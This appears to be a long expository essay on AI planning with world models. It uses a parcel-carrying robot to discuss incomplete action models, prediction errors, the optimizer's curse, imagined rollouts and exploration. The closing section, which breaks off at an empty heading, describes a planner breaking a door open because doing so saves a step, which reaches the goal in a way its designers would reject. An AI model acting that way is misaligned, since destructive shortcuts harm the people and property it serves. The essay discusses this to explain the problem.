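Adding an action can make the errand possible again. Suppose the hall has a doorstop, and the robot can use it to wedge the door open after unlocking it. The table now needs two versions of entering, one through a wedged door, which stays open, and one through an unwedged door, which locks. Liu and Schubert (2011) note in *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* that versions like these can replace effects that occur only under certain conditions.

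Regressing *t* through the wedged version gives a subgoal that includes "door wedged". Regressing that through the wedging action gives "robot in hall, door open, parcel in storeroom", and the planner continues as before. The new plan has nine steps. The planner has added a step that removes the condition under which the harmful effect would occur. Planning researchers call this kind of repair *confrontation*, and Pollock credits it to Penberthy and Weld.

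### Why no table is complete

The door example was easy to correct because someone knew what was missing. But nobody can write down everything that matters, for reasons described by three old problems in AI.

The first is the *frame problem*, which STRIPS avoided by treating every fact not listed in an action's effects as unchanged. *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) traces it to work by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969. The parcel errand has 17 actions and 13 facts, and the action changes the fact in only 34 of the 221 possible pairs. The STRIPS convention can therefore make 187 statements that a fact stays the same unnecessary.

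But the convention also turns every missing effect into a false prediction, such as that the self-locking door will stay unlocked.

The *qualification problem* is that a list of preconditions is never complete. Pollock gives the example of lighting a match. He knows that the match must be dry and that it needs enough oxygen and not too much wind, but he can't list every condition. He proposes that a planner assume the unlisted conditions hold, as they normally do. The parcel robot has to assume that the key isn't bent and that nobody is leaning against the door. It will occasionally be wrong, but it would never set out if it had to check every such possibility.

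The *ramification problem* is how to account for an action's indirect effects. If the parcel contains a mug, carrying the parcel to the office moves the mug too. Listing the contents of every container under every action would be impractical, so the agent needs to infer these effects from general rules, such as that the contents of a box move with the box. Liu and Schubert's system applies an action's listed effects and then draws a limited number of further conclusions from general knowledge. The limit keeps the computation manageable, but the system misses any consequence that takes more inferences than the limit allows.

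Pollock also objects to the assumption that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, which he calls "obviously silly". People make plans without believing it. They expect only that the facts their plan depends on will last long enough, and they give up that expectation when they learn otherwise. In his account, something being true now is a reason to expect it to be true later, but the reason weakens as time passes. If the robot saw the key in the office a minute ago, it has a better reason to go there than if it saw the key yesterday.

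This expectation is difficult to make precise. Suppose someone strikes a dry, unlit match. If facts normally persist, the match should still be dry when struck, so it should light. But the fact that it is unlit should persist too. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott pointed out this kind of conflict in 1986, and many researchers proposed resolving it by working forward in time. The match is still dry when someone strikes it, and striking it then overrides the expectation that it will stay unlit.

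But working forward gives a strange answer when a car has disappeared from a car park and its owner knows that a thief took it at one of two times. The owner would assume that the car was still there at the earlier time and conclude, without evidence, that the thief took it at the later one. Pollock therefore uses the forward order only where cause and effect link the conflicting expectations, as with the match.

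Pollock also has to restrict which statements persist. Suppose the robot sees the key in the office, so the statement "the key is in the office or the storeroom light is on" is true. Later the key is gone. If the robot expected the combined statement to persist, it would conclude that the light is on. He has no general test for which statements an agent may carry forward, and calls this an unsolved philosophical problem.

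### Plans adopted provisionally

A planner that combines plans for two goals has to check whether any step in one spoils the other. If it has a finite, complete table of what each action changes, it can look this up. Pollock argues that an agent in a complex environment can't rely on such a table and has to work out the consequences of its actions by reasoning from what it knows, and sometimes by investigating.

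That reasoning may eventually reveal that one plan interferes with the other, but if there is no interference, it may go on forever, because failing to find a problem so far doesn't prove that there isn't one. An agent that insisted on proof would never carry out a plan. Pollock therefore has the agent assume that the combined plan works, keep looking for interference, and withdraw or repair the plan if it finds any.

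He supports this with a theorem about what computers can list. A set is *recursively enumerable* if a program can list all its members, given unlimited time. It is *recursive* if a program can also determine whether any item belongs to it. According to the theorem, if the set of true rules of the form "doing *A* in circumstances *C* brings about *G*" is recursively enumerable but not recursive, no program can list all and only the correct pairs of planning problems and plans.

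The proof turns a question about a rule into a planning problem. Suppose a program could list all the correct plans, and the robot wants to know whether entering the storeroom locks the door:

1. The robot starts in the hall with the door unlocked. Entering the storeroom also advances a counter that has no other effect.
2. The goal is for the counter to have advanced and the door to be unlocked.
3. The one-step plan "enter the storeroom" is correct exactly when entering does not lock the door.
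4. The robot runs two programs side by side, one that lists the true rules and one that lists the correct plans. Either the rule "entering locks the door" appears in the first list or the plan appears in the second.

The robot therefore always gets an answer. The same method would work for any other rule, so the set of rules would be recursive, which contradicts the assumption.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Pollock accepts that the assumption fails for a fixed, finite set of actions like the robot's. It also fails for a neural network that always returns a prediction after a fixed amount of computation, because a program can determine what the network predicts for any state and action. But a planner that uses the network can confirm only that the network predicts no interference between two plans. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for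 every problem, and many particular plans may still be easy to verify.

The practical argument for provisional planning is stronger than the argument from the theorem. A robot with a small, finite table can check its plan completely and still lock itself in if the table is wrong, so it has to be ready to revise the plan whether or not it can finish the check.

Pollock implemented the method in a planner called OSCAR. He proved that if OSCAR searches systematically and has all the relevant facts, it finds a correct plan whenever one exists and eventually endorses only correct plans. He describes the program as a proof of concept and expects it to run more slowly than ordinary planners. He considers ordinary planners the better choice when people can supply all the relevant knowledge in advance.

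### An agent inside the world it models

Pollock's agent could keep learning about its surroundings but could never learn everything about them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that a real agent is part of the environment it models and smaller than that environment. A fully detailed model of the building would include the robot and the memory that stores the model. The robot's model of itself would have to be as big as the robot, leaving no room to model the rest of the building.

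This argument allows some kinds of self-description. A program can contain its own source code, and Demski and Garrabrant discuss one that does. But source code is much shorter than a full record of the running machine's state, and a description of the rest of the world still has to fit in memory.

This matters for learning because standard theory often assumes *realizability*, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the true one. If an agent uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward the hypotheses that predict best, one guarantee holds even without realizability. The agent's total prediction loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of any hypothesis with starting probability *p* by at most log₂(1/*p*). For a starting probability of 1/8, this limit is three bits, however long the agent runs.

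But the agent may still misunderstand how the world works. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the door locks itself 90% of the time or 10% of the time, but the door actually locks whenever a window in the hall is open. The robot's beliefs may swing back and forth as people open and close the window, and it will never learn to check the window. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent can have such endless swings, unreliable probabilities and mistaken beliefs about causes when it lacks realizability, meaning that the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers.

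Even unlimited memory wouldn't always allow an agent to model the world accurately, because the world may react to the model. One example is a map of a road that is still under construction. If the builders see the map and deliberately choose a different route, no map of the final route can be correct.

Modelling oneself also causes trouble with choosing. The robot's table accepts any possible action as an input, so the robot can compare what would follow from each. If the model also included the way the robot makes decisions, it would already predict which action the robot will take. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero. The probability of any result *B*, given that it takes the $10, is then undefined:

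*P*(*B* | take $10) = *P*(*B* and take $10) / *P*(take $10) = 0/0

An agent that reasons by formal proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that knows its own program and searches for proofs about how much money each choice brings. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let *S* be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0":

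1. If the agent finds a proof of *S*, it takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
2. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half of *S* is true as well.
3. A proof of *S* would therefore make *S* true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*.

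Given enough time to search, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake.

Making an agent uncertain about its own behaviour often doesn't help. The agent might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, expect disaster after such damage, and so always turn left. Making it try each action at unpredictable moments helps more, because it then learns from real results. But an action can have different results when taken as a random experiment than when taken routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer might overlook a rare theft committed as a random experiment, but would not hire an agent that steals whenever it can.

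They think the problem shows that theorists don't yet understand how an agent inside the world should reason about actions it won't take. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will be unable to choose the larger sum, which people do without difficulty. Ordinary planners avoid the problem by leaving their own decision-making out of the model.

### Plans that depend on what the agent finds

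Sometimes an agent knows which information it lacks. *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information* (Tuan, Baral and Son, 2006) gives the example of a would-be prince facing two rooms, one with a tiger and one with a princess. No fixed sequence of actions is safe, because the prince can't tell which door to open. But he has a sensor that can smell the tiger, so he can find out where it is and then open the other door.

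Smelling is a *sensing action*, which changes what the agent knows but not the world. A plan that includes one is a *conditional plan*, in which later steps depend on what the agent observes. Tuan and colleagues represent the agent's knowledge with two sets, *T* for the facts it knows to be true and *F* for those it knows to be false. Every other fact is unknown. A sensing action moves an unknown fact into *T* in one branch of the plan and into *F* in another.

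If the robot suspects that the storeroom door might lock itself, it can examine the latch after unlocking the door. If the door is self-locking, the robot wedges it open before entering. Otherwise, the robot just enters. A planner can also work backward through such a plan. Both branches need the robot to be in the hall, the door to be open and the parcel to be in the storeroom, so these facts must hold before the robot examines the latch. The robot doesn't need to know beforehand whether the door is self-locking, because the plan has a branch that works in either case.

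Tuan and colleagues prove that every plan their backward method finds also works when traced forward. They also prove that for every plan a forward search finds, the backward method finds the same plan or an equivalent one.

Conditional plans are harder to find than fixed ones, partly because ten independent yes-or-no observations can produce 1,024 combinations of results. A conditional plan also fails if none of its branches matches the situation. The planner can include sensing actions only for facts that the model represents, so a robot whose table has no entry for self-locking doors has no reason to examine the latch.

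### Watching a plan as it runs

Such a robot can still discover that its plan has gone wrong if it checks after every action, as Shakey did, that the facts the remaining steps rely on are still true. The plan's causal links record those facts.

In the self-locking door example, the robot detects as soon as it is inside that the link between unlocking the door and leaving is broken. If it checked only the next action's preconditions, it would pick up the parcel before discovering the problem. Monitoring works best for mistakes that the agent can undo, and here even the earlier warning comes too late, because replanning can't help when no available action leads out of the room.

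Liu and Schubert built an agent called ME that replans continually in a small simulated world. Each action has two definitions, one that ME plans with and one that determines what really happens. In ME's version, for example, a drink takes one unit of time and completely relieves its thirst. In the simulation, outside events such as rain or fire can interrupt ME's actions. ME looks a few steps ahead, carries out one action, observes what it can at its location, and plans again.

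ME did worse when Liu and Schubert removed its ability to plan ahead. Its total reward also fell greatly when they made it pursue one goal almost exclusively, because it passed up other opportunities. They ran these tests in a simple world they had designed.

ME updates its beliefs about the current situation, but it doesn't learn new effects for its actions. A parcel robot built this way that locked itself in would do so again if a colleague let it out and sent it on the same errand the next day.

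### Repairing the model after a failed prediction

To avoid repeating the mistake, the robot has to change its table. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, an agent that does this in puzzle games. It has two models. People wrote the first, a short table of general actions such as "move to" and "push the box into a hole". The second is a Python program that predicts what each button press does. The language model GPT-4o writes this program after seeing the results of up to ten random actions.

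TheoryCoder then works as follows:

1. A standard planner uses the table to find a sequence of general actions.
2. A search through the Python model finds the button presses for each general action.
3. TheoryCoder carries out the plan and records what happens.
4. If the plan fails, TheoryCoder compares the predicted and actual changes and sends any differences to the language model, which revises the program.
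5. If there are no differences to explain the failure, TheoryCoder tries other general actions whose preconditions hold, to find out what the model is missing.

Ahmed and colleagues compared TheoryCoder with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model that planned each level directly. The o1 model had up to six attempts per level and saw the results of its earlier ones. TheoryCoder solved every level. The table counts calls to the language model.

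| Game | Levels | Solved by o1 | Calls to o1 | Calls by TheoryCoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baba Is You | 13 | 8 | 39 | 7 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 12 | 49 | 2 |
| Sokoban | 5 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Push Boulders | 4 | 1 | 19 | 1 |

TheoryCoder's advantage came mostly from reusing the same model on many levels. Four of its 11 calls wrote the first version of the program for each game. Only seven were repairs, six of them in Baba Is You, a game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules.

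Four of the repairs were for one missing effect. Pushing a rock into a pool of goop makes both disappear, which clears a path. The first revision removed the rock but left the goop. The second made the goop disappear when the player's character touched it, and the third made an irrelevant change. The fourth removed both the rock and the goop. The observations showed that a prediction was wrong, but the language model had to guess the rule behind the error. Ahmed and colleagues found that the model overlooked some errors when they did not label the observations with the general action TheoryCoder was attempting.

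People had also supplied some important effects in advance. In BabyAI, o1 sometimes unlocked a door and then blocked its own way by dropping the key in the doorway. TheoryCoder avoided this because its table required that a dropped object not end up near the door. In Sokoban, the designers added a condition that no other box may be stuck after the player pushes one into a hole. Without it, the planner could push one box into a hole while trapping another in a corner.

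An agent can learn from a failed prediction only if it can recover from the failure. TheoryCoder plays deterministic games and can retry a level after failing, but a robot shut in a storeroom may have nobody to let it out so it can try again.

In a later version, TheoryCoder-2, the language model also writes the table of general actions. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) first gave it one BabyAI level that required picking up a key and another that required unlocking a door. TheoryCoder-2 then solved two of three levels that combined these skills, using about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens on each. A version that started each level without knowledge from earlier levels used about 45,000.

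TheoryCoder-2 still depended on people to describe the state in a useful way. The researchers first represented open doors and closed doors as two separate kinds of object, and the language model wrote code that wrongly assumed an open door would disappear from the state. When they represented a door as one object that could be closed or not, and locked or not, the model consistently wrote correct code.

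## Prediction errors that planning makes worse

A world model that covers every action can still predict some of the results wrongly. Suppose the parcel robot's model predicts each next state correctly 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and one wrong state makes the rest of the rollout wrong. The probability that the whole rollout is correct is then 0.99⁸, or about 92%, for eight steps and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 100 steps.

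Some errors do less damage because the rollout can become accurate again. If the model places the robot slightly too far left in the hall, it may still correctly predict that the robot will reach the storeroom door. Other errors gradually erase information the planner needs. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) measured this in a driving simulator. When the model's internal state was based on real observations, it indicated fairly well whether there was an obstacle, but this signal weakened by 57% over 15 imagined steps. The planner avoided none of the obstacles unless the researchers gave it the obstacles' coordinates.

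### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* limits how far such errors can distort the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for one policy that runs in both the real environment and the model. Every reward lies between 0 and 1. In each state, the model's expected reward is wrong by at most ε_R, and its next-state probabilities are wrong by at most ε_T, adding up the differences over all next states. For a discount factor γ below 1, the true value *V* and the model's value *V̂* then satisfy

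|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step has the largest possible value, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The model can get the reward wrong at every step, so the first term multiplies ε_R by this sum.

The second term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice. A single wrong transition can put the agent in a state where it loses all later rewards, which are worth up to 1/(1 − γ). The second factor is there because the model can make such an error at every step. The 2 is there because ε_T counts misplaced probability twice. Moving 1% of the probability from one state to another changes two probabilities by 0.01 each, so ε_T is 0.02.

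With that error and perfectly predicted rewards, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and 99 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99. In the second case the agent looks ten times further ahead, and the bound is 110 times larger.

A bound of 99 out of 100 says almost nothing. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to double counting, because the usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the total probability at each step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They track how much the real and predicted distributions over states still overlap. After *t* steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which in this example is 37% after 100 steps. Their bound is

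|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

This gives a bound of about 50 instead of 99, and no smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions. In the worst case, the agent actually stays in a rewarding state forever, but the model gives it a 1% chance at each step of entering a worthless state and never leaving.

Suppose a model's error in estimating the value of any policy stays within some bound. An agent that uses the model to choose its policy can lose up to twice that bound, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy by the full bound and overestimate the value of the chosen one by the same amount.

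Real errors can be far smaller than the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests the original lemma on a small problem about when to replace an engine. With 25 observations of each action in each state, the bound averaged 14.0, but the actual error in the value was 0.50. The learned model also led to the correct policy in every run. An agent can therefore find the best policy even when its model gives inaccurate values, as long as those values rank the options correctly.

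### Picking the most overrated plan

The simulation lemma concerns a policy fixed in advance, but a planner compares many candidates and picks the one that looks best. Suppose the robot considers 100 actions whose true value is 0, and its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5, so the action the robot picks will nearly always turn out worse than predicted.

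*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on business decisions, named this effect. In its simplest example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of 0, and the expected disappointment is 0.85. With 1,000 options it would be about 3.2. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, because a clearly better option is usually chosen for its true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed the shrinkage in a correction to their figures.

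When all the options are equally good, the robot loses nothing by choosing the most overrated one. The curse does harm when it leads the robot to pass over a better option. If one action is worth 1 and nine others are worth 0, with the same noise as before, the robot picks the good action about 34% of the time. With 99 worthless actions, it picks the good one only about 8% of the time.

*Search or Scoring?* (2026) applies this to planners that use learned world models. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates matters, because a shared error doesn't change their order. If this part has standard deviation σ and the candidates are about equally good, the best-looking of *N* candidates is overrated by roughly σ√(2 log *N*). (The formula is somewhat too high for small *N*. For 100 candidates it gives 3.0σ, while the exact figure is 2.5σ.) A larger search helps when σ is small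 compared with the real differences between candidates, because a planner that fails then probably never tried a good one. When σ is large, a larger search mostly finds candidates that are more overrated.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate toward the average value expected of such options. If true values vary about as much as the noise, the adjusted value is about halfway between the prediction and the average. This corrects the robot's expectations, but it changes the robot's choice only if some predictions are noisier than others, because noisier predictions move further toward the average.

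A learned model is also less accurate for some actions than for others. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) points out that a model learns from the actions in its training data, while a planner samples actions from a different distribution. The more the two distributions differ, the less reliable the model may be on the planner's first candidates. Further search can then lead the planner toward actions that are rare in the training data and that the model happens to rate too highly.

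### Predicted and real results

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured this in a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The planner started from random actions and adjusted them up to 90 times, each time in the direction that most reduced the predicted distance to a subgoal. At 720 moments, the researchers also carried out the actions in the simulator. The first ten adjustments reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0 on the model's internal scale. After 30 it was 22.8, and after 90 it had risen to 23.4. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the predicted and real distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

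The predicted cost of an action is its real cost minus the amount by which the model underestimates it. The direction that reduces the predicted cost fastest therefore combines the direction that reduces the real cost with the direction that increases the underestimate. Once the planner has made the easy real improvements, it can keep reducing the predicted cost just by choosing actions whose costs the model underestimates more.

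Liu and colleagues then tested whether the same model could at least compare finished plans. At each of 300 moments, they took eight plans from each of three sources and ran them all from the same starting state.

| Source of the eight plans | How often the model picked the best | Average optimism | Real distance after the chosen plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long gradient search | 12.0% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
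| Recorded actions from similar states | 27.0% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A network that proposes actions for the goal | 22.0% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model did no better than chance at ranking the plans found by searching it. It ranked the other plans better than chance, though far from perfectly. It ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but they gave the worst result because nobody had chosen them for the current goal.

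The gap between predicted and actual return doesn't always depend on how hard the planner searches. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a navigation task. All of them overestimated their return by about 2, and the gap was slightly larger for longer horizons. A planner that combined gradients with sampling overestimated no more than one that used sampling alone. The shared error came mainly from a value estimate that the training method deliberately set high. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap on the one task it examined in detail, in which a two-link arm swings itself upright. It attributes this to the short horizon and to replanning at every step.

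### More accurate models that plan no better

Researchers usually train a world model to reduce its average prediction error, but a planner needs the model to rank options correctly. This difference is called *objective mismatch*. For example, a model can lower its average error by predicting a hall's wallpaper more accurately, but that doesn't help a robot decide whether to fetch a key.

In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) measured which prediction errors most distort the predicted score in models of Atari games. They had each model predict 60 steps of play and compared the result with a recording of the same actions. They then replaced a few predicted steps with the recorded ones and measured how much closer the predicted score came to the true score. Replacing the steps around each point scored or game lost removed a median of 70% of the error. Replacing the same number of random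 steps removed 17%, and replacing those with the largest pixel errors removed 15%. The frames around points and losses looked about as accurate as the rest. In Freeway, fewer than three of the 60 steps accounted for 69% of one model's error.

Boxing was one of the exceptions. The same model predicted a return of 6.67 when the true return was 2.31, and correcting the scoring steps removed only 12% of the error.

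Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, compared four models with the same planner in a simulated arena full of obstacles. The most accurate model had half the prediction error of the least accurate, but the planner performed about equally well with both, with collisions in 12% and 14% of runs. A model that averaged the predictions of three networks was the second most accurate, but using it led to collisions in 38% of runs. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't see everything and a small difference in position can mean a crash. When the agent sees the whole state and small errors have small effects, more accurate models tend to lead to better plans.

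A planner can also choose badly because of how it scores its predictions. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) separates this cause from prediction error by giving the planner the real future of each candidate and letting it choose again. If it still chooses badly, the scoring was at fault; otherwise, the predictions were. For example, even with a perfect world model, a planner that compares camera images might score a future where the robot is in the right place without the parcel higher than one where it has the parcel but is still in the hall.

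### Training on imagined transitions

Errors can do more lasting harm when an agent learns from its predictions, because they then change the value estimates it will use later. Van Hasselt and colleagues give a two-state example in which the estimates grow without limit. The discount factor is 0.99, and the value estimate is *w* for the first state and 2*w* for the second. There are no rewards, so the correct *w* is 0.

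Suppose each state is equally likely to come next, but the agent starts all its imagined transitions from the first state. The update moves the estimate for that state, *w*, toward the discounted average of the estimates for the two possible next states:

0.99 × (0.5 × *w* + 0.5 × 2*w*) = 1.485*w*

If *w* is positive, it rises, but the estimate for the second state rises with it, so the target moves further away. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, *w* grows from 1 to about 114 in 100 updates. If half of the updates started from the second state, they would pull *w* back toward 0.

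The model in this example is perfectly accurate. The estimates diverge because the agent imagines reaching a state but never starts an update from it. A learned model makes this more likely because it can predict states that don't occur in the agent's stored experience. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that linear value estimates like these can't diverge when the agent replays complete real episodes evenly. They also stress that divergence is only a possibility, and many agents train on imagined data without it.

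Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) is a widely used method that adds short imagined rollouts to the training data of a model-free method, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). In *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that MBPO beat SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym. On many tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, MBPO learned more slowly than SAC, and on several it never did better than random behaviour. This happened even though each rollout lasted only one step. When they replaced the learned model with the simulator, MBPO began to learn, but on four of six tasks it still wasn't consistently more efficient than SAC.

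A year after calling the gap fundamental, the two researchers found a simple repair for much of it. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) describes two problems with the network that MBPO trains to predict both states and rewards. On the failing task they studied most closely, the rewards were so small compared with the state variables that the network hardly learned them and predicted rewards near zero. Because the network generated most of the training data, the value estimates collapsed too. The network also predicted the change in state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions less certain. Correcting both problems let MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had failed, but neither correction was enough alone.

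### How long a rollout should be

Short rollouts from real states are the standard protection against compounding error. The agent picks a state it has visited, predicts a few steps from there, and uses a value estimate for everything later. This can work well, as MBPO's results in Gym show. But short rollouts limit only the errors that build up over many steps. On the Control Suite tasks where MBPO failed, its model was often badly wrong after a single step.

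A short rollout also relies heavily on the value estimate at its end. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.99 after one step, 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.08 after 256. If the estimate is too high, a longer rollout can reduce the total error even though its later predictions are worse.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested long rollouts on agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. They trained an *ensemble* of 100 models on the same data. The models' predictions tend to match in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones, so the program ended a rollout when their disagreement exceeded the highest level found in the recordings. Many rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps. The agents averaged 80.1 on 12 simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is roughly expert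 performance. With a stricter limit, which 90% of the recorded data stayed below, rollouts were much shorter, the value estimates became far too high, and the average score fell to 22.5.

These agents had no other protection against overestimation, so the result isn't evidence against short rollouts in methods that have such protection. It does mean the best rollout length depends on whether the model or the value estimate is less reliable.

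### Penalties for uncertainty

A planner can also subtract the ensemble's disagreement from the predicted reward. This penalty counteracts the optimizer's curse by lowering the scores of candidates whose predictions are least certain. Ni and colleagues added penalties of different strengths to their method.

| Strength of penalty | 12 walking and running tasks | 9 similar tasks with less varied data | 4 maze tasks |
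| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

On average the penalties didn't help, but their effect varied widely. For a one-legged hopping robot with recordings of moderate quality, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Some methods designed around caution also did better overall. The best scored 83.6 on the first set of tasks. On a larger set of six maze tasks, the best cautious method that used a model scored 64.9, compared with 28.8 for Ni and colleagues' method. Their method did best when the recordings showed poor behaviour, or moderately good behaviour in a wide range of situations. They tuned two settings for each task by testing agents in the real environment, as is common in this field, so an agent without that access might do worse.

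Penalising disagreement between models is useful only if they disagree most where harm is likely. In Wang's arena, the penalty raised collisions from 26% to 34%. The models disagreed most where the robot's surroundings were hard to interpret, which had little to do with how close it was to an obstacle. The penalty steered the robot toward predictable places, some of which were narrow corridors. Penalising paths that passed close to obstacles cut collisions to 1%, and a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%. Wang contrasts these signals, as feedback from the world, with the model's own uncertainty. But the planner still used the model to predict how near each path would come to an obstacle, so a more cautious interpretation is that a planner should penalise the harm it is meant to avoid.

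An ensemble also can't flag an error that all its members share. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that two relatives of MBPO failed in the same way as the original, although both used uncertainty to filter or penalise imagined data. Both recovered once the researchers repaired the underlying model.

### Models trained for planning

Another approach is to train the model on what the planner needs. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from this approach, since Lobel and Parr have shown that better mathematics can't tighten the simulation lemma much further.

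A model can predict the value of each candidate plan directly, without simulating the states in between, as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proposes for agents that do machine-learning research. If the predicted values are never wrong by more than ε, the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, however many steps the plan has. If the planner instead simulates *H* steps, this gap can grow in proportion to *H*. But a directly predicted value may be harder to learn accurately, and it is of little use when the goal changes.

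Milder versions keep the simulation. D-JEPA, for example, improved a robot arm's success rate by training the model to rank actions better. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) gives more weight in training to combinations of scene and action that are rare in the data. According to the paper, extra computation at decision time is not a reliable way to improve accuracy, because simulating each candidate's future many times averages out the random variation between rollouts but leaves the systematic error.

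Liu and Tang improved their predictions by switching to a diffusion model, which samples one possible next frame. Their original models gave one prediction for each frame and often left out the moment when a player scored. In Freeway, the diffusion model drew 94% of these moments recognisably, up from 9%. The error in the predicted return fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

Another approach is to change the planner instead of the model. Liu and colleagues' CriticJEPA uses a trained network to propose actions like those in the recordings, makes at most a few small adjustments, and uses the unchanged world model only to choose among the results. In the maze, this raised the success rate from 67.6% to 89.1% with about 4% of the computation, and two adjustments worked better than twenty.

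### Frequent replanning

The benefit of replanning after every action, as in model-predictive control, depends on why the planner was failing. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead and never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23% of episodes. Observing and replanning after every step raised this to 30%, while looking 30 steps ahead without observations raised it to 36%. Fresh observations gave the planner its current state, but five steps were too few to show which actions led toward a distant goal.

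Replanning also leaves the model's errors in place, so a robot that replans without learning may repeat the same mistake.

### Acting on a false shortcut

A robot that learns can benefit from its mistake, as in the false shortcut that van Hasselt and colleagues describe. If its model wrongly predicts an unlocked back door from the hall to the storeroom, the robot can correct the model by going to look. The optimism that makes planners overrate their plans also leads them to the places where their model most needs correction.

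Optimism can make exploration far more efficient. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment of size *n* in which an agent that moves at random takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps to first reach the goal. An agent that assumes every untried action leads straight to the goal takes on the order of *n*² steps. For *n* = 20, 2ⁿ is about a million and *n*² is 400.

Pessimistic errors don't get corrected this way. If there is a back door but the model predicts a wall, the robot never goes there and so never discovers the mistake. A strong penalty for uncertainty can have the same effect, as Ni and colleagues show with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently cautious agent plays that machine forever. An agent that considers the full range of possibilities tries the other one for a while, then settles on whichever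 pays more. Over 100 plays, trying a machine that never pays ten times would cost the agent about five payouts, but ignoring one that pays 90% of the time would cost it about 40.

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on what the agent loses if it fails, how likely it is to succeed and how often the agent can use the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the back door exists, using it would save the robot two steps per errand, and looking for it in vain would add four steps. Looking adds an expected 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 steps and saves an expected 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 steps per errand, so it is worthwhile if the robot has more than 18 errands to run.

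A trial is harder to justify if its failure can't be undone. A robot that gets stuck behind a self-locking door can't finish its current errand or any later one, and it may never get to use what it has learned. Its model may also predict this risk poorly, because even a capable agent may not have learned about rare events. Such trials are safer in a simulator, or with a person nearby who can open the door.

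## Plans that reach the goal in unwanted ways

A planner whose predictions are all correct can still choose a plan that its designers would have rejected. Suppose the parcel robot gets an arm strong enough to force the storeroom door from the hall, which leaves the door open and broken. The robot's goal is still that the parcel is in the office, so a plan that breaks the door can satisfy it.

When the planner works backward to "door open", it now has two actions that can make this true. Unlocking the door requires the key, but forcing it requires only that the robot be in the hall, so the robot can leave the key where it is. The new plan has seven steps instead of eight. If the planner penalizes each step but not a broken door, it forces the door.

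### Options the designers did not consider

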